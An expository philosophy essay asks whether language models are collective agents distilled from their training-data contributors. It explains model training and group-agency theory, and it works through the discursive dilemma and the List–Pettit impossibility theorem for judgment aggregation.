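# Language models as distilled collective agents rather than individual minds

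## Language models and the many people whose text they learn from

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model learns its grammar, its facts and many of its opinions from text by millions of people, and its developer then adjusts it using the judgments of more people. Users still tend to talk to an assistant as they would to one person. Philosophers have long studied companies, courts and states, which also give a single answer that depends on many people, and which on some accounts have beliefs and aims of their own. Whether a language model is like a person, like an organization or like neither affects how consistent we should expect it to be, who is responsible for what it does, and whose values it expresses.

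### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network: a very long list of numbers, its weights, that together turn an input into an output. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the training into two phases. The developer begins with pretraining on an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point in the text the network computes

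P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

which is a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", a trained network might put most of the probability on "be". An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that the writer in fact used, and alters the weights a little so that this token would have come out more probable. After billions of such corrections the network predicts well. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text.

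In this phase, the writer of each passage supplies the right answer through her choice of words, which is all the training uses from her. But those choices also express judgments. When someone writes that a tax is unfair or a film is dull, similar remarks become slightly more probable in similar contexts. The people who wrote the training text are the model's contributors, though most of them wrote for other purposes.

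There are a great many of them. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used more than ten trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The text came from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), from the company's own web crawler, from licensed and private collections, from physical texts, and from the chats of users who allowed it. The languages run from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton. The summary counts tokens and not people, but rough arithmetic helps. A million tokens would fill seven or eight novels. If every contributor had written that much, ten trillion tokens would take ten million contributors, and most people who post online write far less. (Some of the text comes from other models, which pulls the estimate back down.)

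The developer also has to judge which text counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, lists deduplication and classification among the filters. Deduplication alone changes the weight of different people's words, because a paragraph that a thousand sites have copied no longer counts a thousand times.

Pretraining yields a base model, which Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because its training text also contains lists of questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a consistent manner and values. The developer trains it further on sample exchanges that show how a good assistant replies, so the people who write or select those samples help decide what "good" means.

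Many developers also write guidelines. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company post-trained Fable 5.1 to match that description. Its author list names five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude also uses the document to produce synthetic training data. Some of the judgments in post-training therefore come from a model, which learned its own judgments indirectly from people.

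Language models also learn from raters. In preference training, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answers raters pick. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms for this "preference selection", as well as for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which they try to provoke bad behavior. Users also provide a little feedback when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

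The number of people shrinks at each stage, from millions of contributors to a paid workforce to a few guideline writers, but their influence over the assistant's stated values probably does not. A guideline writer can add a sentence about honesty that the developer then trains the assistant to follow in every conversation, which no contributor to a web forum can do.

### Two senses of "distilled"

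People who describe models in collective terms often use the word "distilled". Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer formerly at OpenAI, used it in a post that Status-Q's *Wisdom of the crowds, or lowest common denominator?* (2024) reprints in part. He wrote that someone who asks an AI a question is really asking a human data labeler "whose average essence was lossily distilled" into a statistical machine. Data labelers are the paid workers of post-training, and "lossily" means that the compression discards detail. Karpathy is therefore describing a fairly small group. Other people use the same image to describe the contributors, and the distinction matters because the two groups may disagree.

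Machine learning uses "distillation" in a narrower sense, for which the usual reference is *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. A developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. The source is a single working system, so the developer can give it any input and copy the output. By contrast, the people whose text a language model learns from never answered a common list of questions, many of them contradict each other, and the model learns only from what they happened to write. Developers also train a single model on both human text and the outputs of other models. Anthropic reports that the training text of Opus 5 included text from other language models, so part of what Opus 5 learned about human writing had already passed through another model.

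The phrase "distilled collective" uses the loose sense, in which training compresses the output of many people into one system.

### The thesis and its rivals

The distilled-collective thesis holds that training compresses the output of a model's contributors into a single agent, one that has beliefs and goals, or states that work like them, and acts on them. This agent is collective, as philosophers take a company or a court to be, so organizational theory should explain it better than individual psychology does.

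Philosophers call an organization of that kind a group agent, meaning that it is itself an agent, distinct from its members. The thesis therefore has two parts, that a language model is an agent and that it is collective, and one can reject either.

Those who think of a model as an individual mind reject the second. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a strong version of this view, which Millière and Buckner summarize. They argue that people reliably recognize in everyday life when someone has answered a question, and by the same standard assistants answer questions all the time. Answering makes sense only if the answerer has beliefs and intentions, so anyone who grants that an assistant answered must grant that it has them too. The argument does not rely on the contributors. If the argument works, the mind belongs to the model in the way a person's mind is her own, whatever books she has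 read.

Others deny that a model is an agent at all. The most thorough sceptics consider talk of a model's beliefs a category error that comes from treating machines as people. The political scientist Henry Farrell accepts the collective half of the thesis but not the agency. In a passage quoted in *The proto-agency of LLMs* (Carrigan, 2024), he compares art made with language models to the movements of a planchette, the pointer on a Ouija board: "a by-product of collective agency, without itself being an agent". Several people push the pointer and it spells out words, but the pointer doesn't mean anything by them. Farrell and others have since classed models as a cultural technology. Carrigan accepts the description of a by-product but thinks there is still a case for some limited agency.

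Agency may also come in degrees, which would soften this dispute. Millière and Buckner report two proposals. Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help towards a goal over several steps, and many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition. Leonard Dung treats agency as having several dimensions. Language models score low on autonomy, since they act only when prompted, but they show some direction towards goals. A defender of the view that language models are distilled collective agents needs to show only a modest kind of agency, but it is harder to show that this agency is collective.

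A language model's origins alone cannot establish that it is a collective agent. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. Training explains how a system got its abilities but leaves open what those abilities are. The same caution applies to inferring that a model is a collective because many people wrote its training text. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), which is about language rather than agency, traces the intelligence of language models to "the cognitive labor of countless human minds" and adds that human intelligence has the same source. A child gets her words, her arithmetic and most of her opinions from other people, yet we still regard her as an individual. The thesis therefore needs some feature of the trained model itself that makes it resemble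 an organization.

### Where the idea comes from

The thesis joins two lines of thought that developed separately, the first of them in philosophy. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List asks whether groups can be "agents over and above their members". He and Philip Pettit argue that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and intentions to groups, not just to their members, and he has since compared such groups with AI systems. The comparison is natural because a company, if it is an agent at all, is an artificial one, designed by people and without a brain. The call for papers for *Social Ontology Faces the Future II*, a June 2025 workshop in Istanbul, describes a "deep analogy between collective and artificial agents" and notes that philosophers ask almost identical questions about both, such as whether they are conscious or capable of emotion.

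Two weeks later, on 3 and 4 July 2025, philosophers met in Oxford for a workshop on this subject. The program, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, had two themes. The first was the analogy between groups and AI systems. One question was whether work on the moral status of groups could help with AI, for instance with responsibility gaps, where someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Another was whether what is known about corporate transparency could help settle what kind of explanation people should want from an AI system. The second theme was whether an AI system could belong to a group agent alongside human beings, and how its presence would affect the group's obligations.

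The Institute for Ethics in AI lists the talks by title, and blame was a recurring topic on the first day. David Storrs-Fox asked whether a mixed group of humans and AI can be blameworthy. Toni Erskine aimed to distinguish "flesh-and-blood, institutional, and synthetic" moral agency to avoid misplaced responsibility. Kendy Hess reversed the usual comparison of AI to organizations in a keynote on organizational structure as a form of AI technology. On the second day, Harry Weir-McAndrew presented a critique of corporate moral agency, so the model for that comparison is itself in dispute. Another talk, "Guilty, but less", by Kamil Mamak, Pekka Mäkelä and Raul Hakli, concerned people who commit crimes in collaboration with AI.

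The idea that a model is made out of a collective goes further than the workshop's themes, that a model can resemble a company or join one. It comes from researchers who study crowds. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) credits the description of models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing" to a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Jason Burton and 27 co-authors. Crowdsourcing means putting a question to many people and pooling their replies. A model's answer resembles what many people have written in reply to similar questions, so the user gets something like a pooled reply without assembling the crowd. Jim Waldo and Soline Boussard also conclude in a study that models "fit the pattern of crowdsourcing", according to The Decoder's *LLMs are consensus machines similar to crowdsourcing, Harvard study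 finds*.

None of this implies agency. If eight hundred visitors to a fair guess the weight of an ox, the average guess may be excellent, but averaging the guesses does not create an agent with beliefs about the ox. The researchers describe a collective without showing that it is an agent, while the philosophers describe an artificial agent that need not be made from anyone's text. Whether the two accounts can be combined is an open question.

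### Whose view does an assistant give?

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it is wrong to eat meat, and the assistant replies that on balance it is. The reply might reflect what contributors most often wrote, what raters liked to read, a principle in the guidelines, or a view that is the model's own, as an individual's would be. It might also depend on the system prompt, the instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Simon Willison quotes one such instruction on his weblog, which has Claude Opus 5 treat US export controls like any other political topic and give "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions". If a company extended that rule to meat, the same model would survey the positions when it could otherwise have taken one.

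Which of these is right affects how we should interpret inconsistent answers. The user may next ask whether fishing is wrong, or rephrase the first question, and get an answer that conflicts with the first. If one person gave both answers, the user could fairly ask her to resolve the conflict. But a committee can reach conflicting views even when each member's own views are consistent. Models give different answers to differently worded prompts, and Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, take this instability as a challenge to the idea that models have stable beliefs.

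Responsibility is harder to assign. Suppose the model's answer persuades the user to put a small child on a badly planned diet, and the child falls ill. The contributors wrote for other readers, the raters judged other answers, and the developer may not have foreseen this one. That looks like a responsibility gap. A similar puzzle arises when a company causes harm though no single employee did anything very wrong, and some philosophers respond by holding the company itself responsible. Someone who takes the collective view could likewise hold the model responsible, though it has no assets to pay damages from.

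Another question is whose values the assistant should express. Some people write more than others, and not everyone writes online. Burton warns, in Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, that minority viewpoints may be missing from a model's answers and that this can create a false sense of agreement. Waldo and Boussard find the consensus in models less accurate on controversial subjects, which users' moral questions are most likely to be about. If a model is a collective agent, its contributors are something like its members, and members of an organization usually have some claim to help decide what it stands for. On the other accounts, they are more like teachers or suppliers of raw material, and giving them a say would need a different justification.

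## What makes a group an agent

People say that a court sentenced a man or that a company broke a contract, as if the court or the company had decided and acted. The distilled-collective thesis extends this way of talking to language models. Whether that makes sense depends on what people mean when they talk this way about courts and companies, and on whether what they say is literally true even in those cases.

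### Three conditions

Philosophers of group agency usually start from a definition of agents in general and then ask which groups meet it. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on his earlier work with Pettit and requires at least three things of an intentional agent:

- It has representational states, which work like beliefs about how things are.
- It has motivational states, which work like desires or goals about how things should be.
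- It can act on its surroundings because of these states, pursuing its goals in a way that fits its beliefs.

List's example of an agent is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. Something much simpler can also be an agent. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe a small robot that moves around a table and stands fallen cylinders upright. Something inside the robot tracks which cylinders have fallen, something else sets it to correct them, and it moves accordingly. It needs no feelings for this. Adult humans can do far more, such as reason about what they ought to do, but List requires that only for moral agency, which is harder to achieve.

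A group agent is an organized collective that itself meets the three conditions, rather than one whose members merely meet them individually. Forty people in a bus queue each have beliefs and goals and act on them, but the queue itself is not an agent. A group is an agent only if some beliefs and goals guide what it does as a group, and these may differ from those of its members. For example, a government department can keep working from a forecast that most of its staff privately think is wrong.

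### How a company could have an intention of its own

Peter French's 1979 article "The Corporation as a Moral Person" gave an influential account of what makes a group an agent. French argued that every company has a corporate internal decision structure, which consists of an organization chart and a set of rules for recognizing a decision as the company's. The chart fixes what positions exist, who reports to whom and who may decide what. Some of the rules concern procedure, such as a quorum or a signature, and others come from company policy. French held that the structure achieves a "subordination and synthesis of the intentions and acts of various biological persons", and that the result is a corporate decision.

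Suppose the board of a food company votes to buy a rival. One director wants a bonus, another owes the chairwoman a favor, and a third hasn't read the papers and votes with the others. The reason recorded in the minutes is that the purchase would take the company into frozen food, in line with the strategy it adopted two years earlier. On French's account, the company bought the rival intentionally and for the recorded reason, because the decision went through the right offices and carried out an established policy. If the third director then bribed a regulator on his own initiative and against the rules, the bribe would be his and not the company's. Corporate intentionality in this sense belongs to the organization, so asking the directors why they voted for the purchase would not reveal it.

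French wanted to show that companies are morally responsible. He thought that causing an event and intending it were enough for moral responsibility. Many philosophers deny this, but his account of intention doesn't depend on it. A practical weakness of the account is that a company's written policy may not be its real one. If the rulebook forbids bribes but managers keep promoting the people who pay them, the company arguably has a policy of bribery that no document records.

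### Pedestrians, strikers, markets and courts

The easiest case is the pedestrians in a street at a given moment, who are a mere aggregate. Each pedestrian's destination explains her path, and List sees no explanatory benefit in also saying that "the pedestrians" want something as a group.

Workers on strike share an aim, each stays away partly because the others do, and together they can win a pay rise that none could win alone. Philosophers call this joint action. List locates the agency here in the individuals, as he does when villagers cooperate to provide something that benefits them all. A striker stays at home because she wants better pay and believes her colleagues will stay out too. Joint action can therefore occur without a group agent, although List notes that group agents often rely on it. The union that called the strike is a more promising candidate for a group agent. It has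 officers, a fund and a negotiating position that its general secretary has to defend even if she would personally settle for less.

A market is harder to classify. When forecasters predict a good harvest, the price of wheat may fall within minutes, and it can reflect information that no single trader has. The price therefore looks rather like a representational state. But like the average guess at the ox's weight, it doesn't serve any goal of the group that produces it. Buyers want a lower price and sellers want a higher one, and nothing in the market acts to bring about either. A journalist who writes that the bond market "wants" spending cuts is summarizing what many lenders are likely to do. Moen (2023) notes in *Groups as fictional agents* that Pettit, who believes in group agents, accepts that such talk about the bond market or the electorate is metaphor.

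A court with several judges also combines people's judgments, but it then acts on the result. Its findings of fact and law work like beliefs, it aims to settle disputes according to law, and it issues orders. Its past rulings constrain its current ones, even if some of the judges have since retired. Dissent among the judges doesn't count against the court's agency. List writes that members of a group agent may disagree deeply and even fight for control, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its overall behavior. A company meets the conditions in a similar way, with its forecasts and accounts working like beliefs and its strategy like goals.

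### The argument that group agents are real

All this might be shorthand. To say that Microsoft intends to raise its profits could be a brief way of saying that its managers, board members or shareholders intend it. List replies with an argument in two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of the behavior of certain organized collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we cannot explain something's behavior without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.

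He concludes that we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

The second premise applies to science in general. Physicists need gravity and electromagnetic fields to explain what they observe, and List considers this a good reason to think they exist. The justification is provisional because a better theory might not include them. He applies the same standard to social science.

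List bases the first premise on how social scientists model organizations. Economists model firms as rational actors, and he remarks that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested maximizer better than any human being. Scholars of international relations have modeled the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a game. In both cases, the modelers attribute goals and beliefs to the organization and predict its behavior from them.

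Their success shows that ascribing agency is useful, but the premise is the much stronger claim that it is indispensable. A model can be useful even when a longer account in terms of people would explain the same things. Moen points out that international-relations theorists usually don't think a country is literally an agent.

List and Pettit support the stronger claim by looking at how groups reach judgments. Majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent, so to act coherently, a group must sometimes adopt a view that few or none of its members hold. List and Pettit argue that if the view isn't the members', it must be the group's. They also compare people in a group to neurons in a brain. The same belief can exist in brains whose neurons are arranged differently, so describing the neurons is a poor way to explain why someone took an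 umbrella. Similarly, a group can keep to a position while its members' attitudes vary.

### "As if" intentions and useful fictions

Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, thinks that a central argument for corporate agents rests on an elementary mistake, the fallacy of division, which is the assumption that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A company may have bought its rival although no one director did, but in his view this doesn't show that the company is something additional to its members, any more than a stack of bricks is something additional to the bricks because it weighs a ton and no single brick does.

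One of the two theses Velasquez defends is that individual members are always causally responsible for what a corporation does. List can accept this, since he agrees that a group agent cannot act unless some of its members act. He denies only that causing the group's action makes it the members' own action.

The other thesis is that corporations have only "as if" intentions. The philosopher John Searle illustrated the idea with someone who calls a lawn thirsty because it needs water, though the grass doesn't want any. Velasquez holds that a company doesn't really intend anything, but allows that people may ascribe intentions to it descriptively, because it behaves as though it had them, or prescriptively, because there is a reason to treat it as though it did.

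On one account, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, anything is an agent if treating it as one lets us predict its behavior usefully and extensively. A lawn fails this test because facts about water and roots predict its behavior better than supposed desires do, but treating a firm as wanting profit does help predict its prices. Pettit uses this account against those who regard group agency as a convenient theoretical fiction, arguing that a group we can successfully interpret as an agent really is one.

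List treats successful interpretation as evidence that something meets the three conditions for agency, not as what makes it an agent. Velasquez can therefore accept that the interpretation works and still insist that a real intention needs the right kind of mental cause. His critics can then ask why neurons can supply such a cause but an organized group of people cannot.

Moen argues against the first premise on the principle that we should ascribe no more mind to a system than its behavior requires. He takes this principle of parsimony from Dennett, and List and Pettit also accept it. He grants that a group may have to adopt judgments its members don't hold, but he argues that the members, not the group, still control what the group judges and have two means of doing so.

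Members can set the agenda. A chairman who opposes a proposal may be able to defeat it by holding a single vote on it, when separate votes on the reasons for it would have committed the group to accepting it. Members can also vote strategically, by misreporting what they believe. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible outcomes, any voting procedure except dictatorship can be manipulated in this way. Franz Dietrich and List later extended the result to votes on connected judgments, and Moen uses their theorem as part of the argument against List.

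A company board can illustrate one of Moen's abstract cases. Three directors vote on whether sales are falling and on whether the factory should close if they are. The two votes together determine the decision about the factory. All three directors know that sales are falling, but two want the factory to stay open. Since those two can't be sure how the second vote will go, they also vote that sales are not falling. The board now officially holds a view that every director knows to be false. The two directors' motives explain this result, which would baffle anyone who treats the board as a single mind with the evidence in front of it.

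Moen concludes that the comparison with neurons fails, because neurons don't have aims of their own and don't adjust their behavior to get outcomes they prefer. He is happy for people to keep talking about what a company believes, provided they understand that only the individuals are real agents.

The factory case does damage List and Pettit's idea that members serve as a group's "eyes and ears". The argument about agendas is weaker. Moen infers that the agenda setter cared most about the proposal if the group rejects it, and most about one of the reasons if the group accepts it. Because this explanation can fit either result, it can't predict which will occur without separate evidence of what she wanted. Such evidence often exists for a board of three, but nobody has it for a company with a hundred thousand employees. An analyst who wants to know whether an airline will match a rival's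 fares does better to ask what the airline is trying to achieve. Moen could answer that this is a fact about what analysts know, not about what exists, but List's argument was about what we need in order to explain things. For large organizations, his first premise looks fairly secure.

### Spokesmen and commitments

An older theory does not require a group to have a mind of its own. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a multitude becomes one person when its members authorize a representative to speak and act for them. His words then count as theirs, much as a client is bound by what her agent signs. Hobbes held that the group is one person because of "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented". The group's will is therefore the king's will when a king represents it, and when an assembly does, the majority's voice counts as the voice of all.

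Pettit reads this as a pragmatic fiction in which people speak of the group as an agent because this makes its decisions seem weightier and more legitimate, although the will behind them belongs to an individual or a committee. He thinks the theory fails for assemblies because majority votes can contradict one another. A spokesman who reported each vote would sometimes commit the group to both sides of a question, and nobody could rely on his word.

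The members must therefore do more than appoint someone to speak for them. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexible pursuit of purposes, acquiescence by individuals, authorizing a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. The idea of authorizing a voice comes from Hobbes, but he left out constructing one, which means making the statements issued in the group's name consistent with one another.

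*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) describes a bootstrapping puzzle about how a group becomes an agent. Pettit says that a set of individuals becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason at the collective level, but it is hard to see how a collective could undertake anything unless it were already an agent. Joint action may resolve the puzzle. Before a housing cooperative exists as an agent, its six founders can act together, as strikers do, to write its rules and agree to follow them.

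Constructing a voice also matters for how Pettit distinguishes real group agents from groups that only seem to be agents. His 2014 chapter *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* separates two kinds of evidence that a system is an agent. One is how it deals with its impersonal environment, as when the robot finds a cylinder behind an obstacle and still sets it upright. The other is how it deals with other agents. Both can be relevant when judging a human being, but he thinks that for groups only dealings with other agents can settle the matter in practice. This is plausible, because a group acts on the physical world through its members, so an explanation in terms of the members is always readily available.

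The test of whether a group is an agent is whether it can enter into contracts and commitments. Suppose a manufacturer promises to deliver a machine in March. The buyer can hold the manufacturer to this even if the salesman has resigned and his replacement thinks the price was too low. If the company denies in April that it ever took the order, the buyer can show it the contract, and the company has to deliver the machine or explain why it hasn't. The wheat market fails this test because people can make contracts only with traders in the market, not with the market itself.

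The pretenders Pettit has in mind are fronts for individual agents, such as a shell company with a single owner. A shell company can sign contracts too, so applying the test means checking what happens when keeping a promise no longer suits the owner. If only his wishes ever decide what the company does, the commitment was his all along. Moen would reject the test even with this refinement. He agrees that some groups behave predictably enough to make commitments, but he explains this too by the choices of their members.

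### Groups as a kind of artificial intelligence

List suggests that we can view group agents as special cases of AI systems, with social hardware in place of electronic. He relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. If that is right, agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware, which are biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in courts and companies. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems and other institutions that can be understood as computations carried out by people. For example, a court's rules of procedure turn evidence, argument and votes into a ruling.

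List also finds similarities in how the two kinds of system work. Both tend to combine inputs from different sources, must be reasonably consistent as a whole to function well, and must revise their beliefs when new information arrives. He mentions these similarities only in passing, as matters for further study.

Even if every group agent is a kind of AI system, it doesn't follow that every AI system is a kind of group agent. List points to a difference between them. A group's members constitute it, and what it thinks and does supervenes on them, which means that, given how the group is organized, its attitudes cannot change unless theirs do. The people who design and operate an AI system typically only cause it to be as it is. List compares them to parents, who do a great deal to shape a child without being parts of her.

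A language model's contributors seem to fall on the causal side. If the judges of a court change their minds and vote accordingly, the court's position changes with them. If a contributor who called a tax unfair in 2015 has since come to support it, or has died, the weights of a model already trained on her words do not change. A court may also follow the rulings of dead judges, but it does so because living judges continue to apply them.

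List wrote in 2021 about systems such as driverless cars, drones and trading programs, and about the people who build and run them. He did not consider people whose words a system learns from. A defender of the distilled-collective thesis could say that these people are more closely tied to a model than its designers are, because the model's answers come from their judgments. But the price of wheat also comes from people's judgments, and that does not make the wheat market an agent. The defender would need to show that training combines contributors' judgments in something like the way a court's procedure combines its judges' votes, producing one position that then guides what the model does.

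## Why a group's judgments can contradict each other

When a court with three judges takes a majority vote on every question in a case, its findings on connected questions can contradict each other. To keep its findings coherent, the court can't just count votes question by question, and much of the philosophical case for group agents rests on what it has to do instead.

### Three judges and a contract

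Suppose a customer sues a builder for breach of contract. Let p be the claim that they had a valid contract, and q the claim that the builder did something such a contract would rule out. The builder is liable if and only if both claims are true. The judges vote as follows.

| | p (valid contract) | q (breach) | p and q (liable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
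| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent. B thinks the contract was valid but the builder kept to it. C thinks the builder did what the customer complains of but had never validly promised not to. The majority, however, contradicts itself by finding that the builder had a valid contract, broke it and isn't liable for breaking it. This happens because different pairs of judges accept p and q, and only A accepts both.

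Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox because it arises when legal doctrine makes a verdict depend on several findings. The modern discussion began with two law professors, Kornhauser and Sager (1986), who objected in *Unpacking the Court* that legal theorists treated judging as a solitary act, although appeal judges almost always sit in groups. In their example, a convicted man appeals on two grounds, that the police coerced his confession and that the court selected the jury improperly. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If they vote on each ground separately, both grounds lose by two to one and the man stays in prison, although two of the three judges think his trial was defective.

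In later work, Kornhauser and Sager used the contract case, which *The Many as One* (2004) sets out in a table much like the one above. Others had noticed the problem before them. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) trace similar puzzles to the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who wrote about court judgments in 1837, and to a 1921 article by R. Vacca in an Italian journal of legal philosophy.

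The US Supreme Court faced this dilemma in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the main example in Porello (2017), *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*. Oreste Fulminante, convicted of murder, was entitled to a new trial if his confession was coerced and had affected the verdict. Five of the nine justices thought each condition was met, but only four thought both were. Fulminante got a new trial because Justice Anthony Kennedy, who didn't think the confession was coerced, deferred to the majority on that point.

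This kind of contradiction is a problem because the judges are making judgments, not expressing preferences. Kornhauser and Sager point out that if one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong. But if one claims that meat is healthier and the other claims that fish is, at least one is wrong. In the contract case, the majority's three answers can't all be right, whatever the facts about the builder.

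### The impossibility theorem

It is natural to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that a very large class of rules has the same defect. They consider judgments that are a plain yes or no, leaving degrees of confidence aside, and set the following requirements for a procedure that turns individual judgments into collective ones:

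- It works for any combination of votes, as long as each voter's own judgments are complete and consistent. List and Pettit call this universal domain.
- It treats voters alike, so the result stays the same if two judges swap ballots. This is anonymity.
- It treats propositions alike. Whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on who votes for it, and if exactly the same people vote for two propositions, the group accepts both or neither. This is systematicity.
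- Its result is complete, which means that for every proposition under consideration the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.
- Its result is consistent. The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation, and it accepts whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted. (List and Pettit list the second half separately, as deductive closure.)

The theorem is that no procedure can meet all these requirements when two or more people judge p, q, "p and q" and the negation of each.

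Majority voting treats all voters equally and all propositions equally, but so do many other rules. A group could require a two-thirds majority or unanimity, or even accept whatever the minority favors, and the theorem would still apply. List and Pettit concede that equal treatment of propositions is the most controversial requirement. A court may think that a finding about a contract should be treated differently from a verdict on liability, and several ways of avoiding the theorem's result depend on treating propositions differently.

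### Proof for three judges

Suppose some procedure meets all the requirements. Because it treats voters alike and propositions alike, only the number of supporters a proposition has can affect whether the group accepts it. So if the group accepts one proposition with two supporters, it must accept every proposition with two supporters.

The procedure has to work for any consistent votes, including those in the table. There, p has two supporters (A and B), as do q (A and C) and "not both p and q" (B and C). "Not p" has only one supporter (C), as does "p and q" (A).

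If two supporters are enough, the group accepts p, q and "not both p and q". It must also accept "p and q", which follows from the first two, so it contradicts itself and the discursive dilemma recurs.

If two supporters are not enough for the group to accept a proposition, it doesn't accept p. Its judgments must be complete, so it accepts "not p", which has one supporter. One supporter is therefore enough, and the group must also accept "p and q", which also has one supporter. But p follows from "p and q", so the group accepts both p and "not p".

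Two supporters are either enough or not, and the group contradicts itself in both cases, so no such procedure exists for three judges.

List and Pettit extend the proof to any larger odd number of voters by adding voters in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of p, q and "not both p and q", so the three still have equal support. The group must therefore accept all three or none, and either choice leads to a contradiction. For an even number of voters, the proof needs only a tie over "p and q". The group must then accept both that proposition and its negation, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

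### Ways out and what they cost

A group can avoid contradictions by giving up one of the requirements. For instance, it might vote only on the premises, p and q, and infer the conclusion from the results. The court would then hold the builder liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't liable.

A group that votes on premises can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine a worker-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The workers agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. One worker doubts the danger, another doubts the guard and a third can't bear the loss, but each accepts the other two conditions. Each condition therefore passes by two to one, and the company gives up the pay rise although every worker opposes it.

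Members may also disagree about which propositions to treat as premises. The workers could instead start from their unanimous view that the sacrifice is a mistake and infer that one of the conditions must be false. The logic allows either direction, so a group can follow this procedure only if it first agrees on where to start.

Voting only on the conclusion avoids imposing a verdict that most members reject. The builder is found not liable, but the court has no collective view on whether he had a contract or broke it. Its judgments are therefore incomplete, which is a serious defect in a court whose reasons are supposed to guide later cases. The political scientist Matthew Hitt argues in *Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court* (2019) that a court that prioritizes resolving many disputes will sometimes fail to give a coherent rationale, while one that insists on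 consistent doctrine will leave many disputes unresolved. *More votes, more irrationality* (2019) nevertheless defends voting on the outcome on pragmatic grounds, against much of the scholarly literature.

Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, argue that many courts don't have to choose between their judges' votes on the result and their votes on particular legal questions. In *R. v. Parranto*, the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada produced four separate opinions, three of which agreed on the result. The result settled the appeal, while the answers to particular legal questions could still influence the law. Courts can keep both sets of votes because the parties need to know who won, and later courts need to know what the judges thought about issues such as contracts or confessions. Courts can also be designed differently. Italian courts, for example,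 don't publish their judges' disagreements. But keeping both sets of votes would be little help to a company that has to act on its premises and its conclusion at once.

*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) proposes that judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more. But judges who already know the tallies can vote for whichever method gives the verdict they want. In the builder's case, B and C could choose to vote on the conclusion, and the metavote would repeat the vote on liability.

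A group can also take questions in order and let earlier answers bind later ones. Most groups have to do something like this, because connected questions rarely come up together. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defense spending in June, then must decide in September whether to cut other spending. If it won't borrow, the earlier promises may commit it to cuts that most of its members oppose.

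The result then depends on the order of the questions. If the judges in the table decide p and q first, they must accept "p and q". If they reject "p and q" first and then accept either p or q, they must reject the other. The same ballots can therefore produce three different sets of judgments, each of which goes against the majority on the question decided last. Kornhauser and Sager call this path-dependence and regard it as a kind of irrationality that also seems unfair, because the outcome of a case can depend on when it came up. Path-dependence also gives power to whoever sets the agenda, one of the means of control that Moen emphasizes.

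Alternatively, a group can treat its votes as provisional. In their 2011 book, List and Pettit describe a procedure in which members take a straw vote on each question, check the result against what the group has already accepted, and discuss what to give up if the two conflict. The judges might decide that the builder is liable after all, or reopen the question of the contract. This is more flexible than a fixed order, but it takes time and requires some members to give way. Two groups with identical votes may also resolve the same conflict differently.

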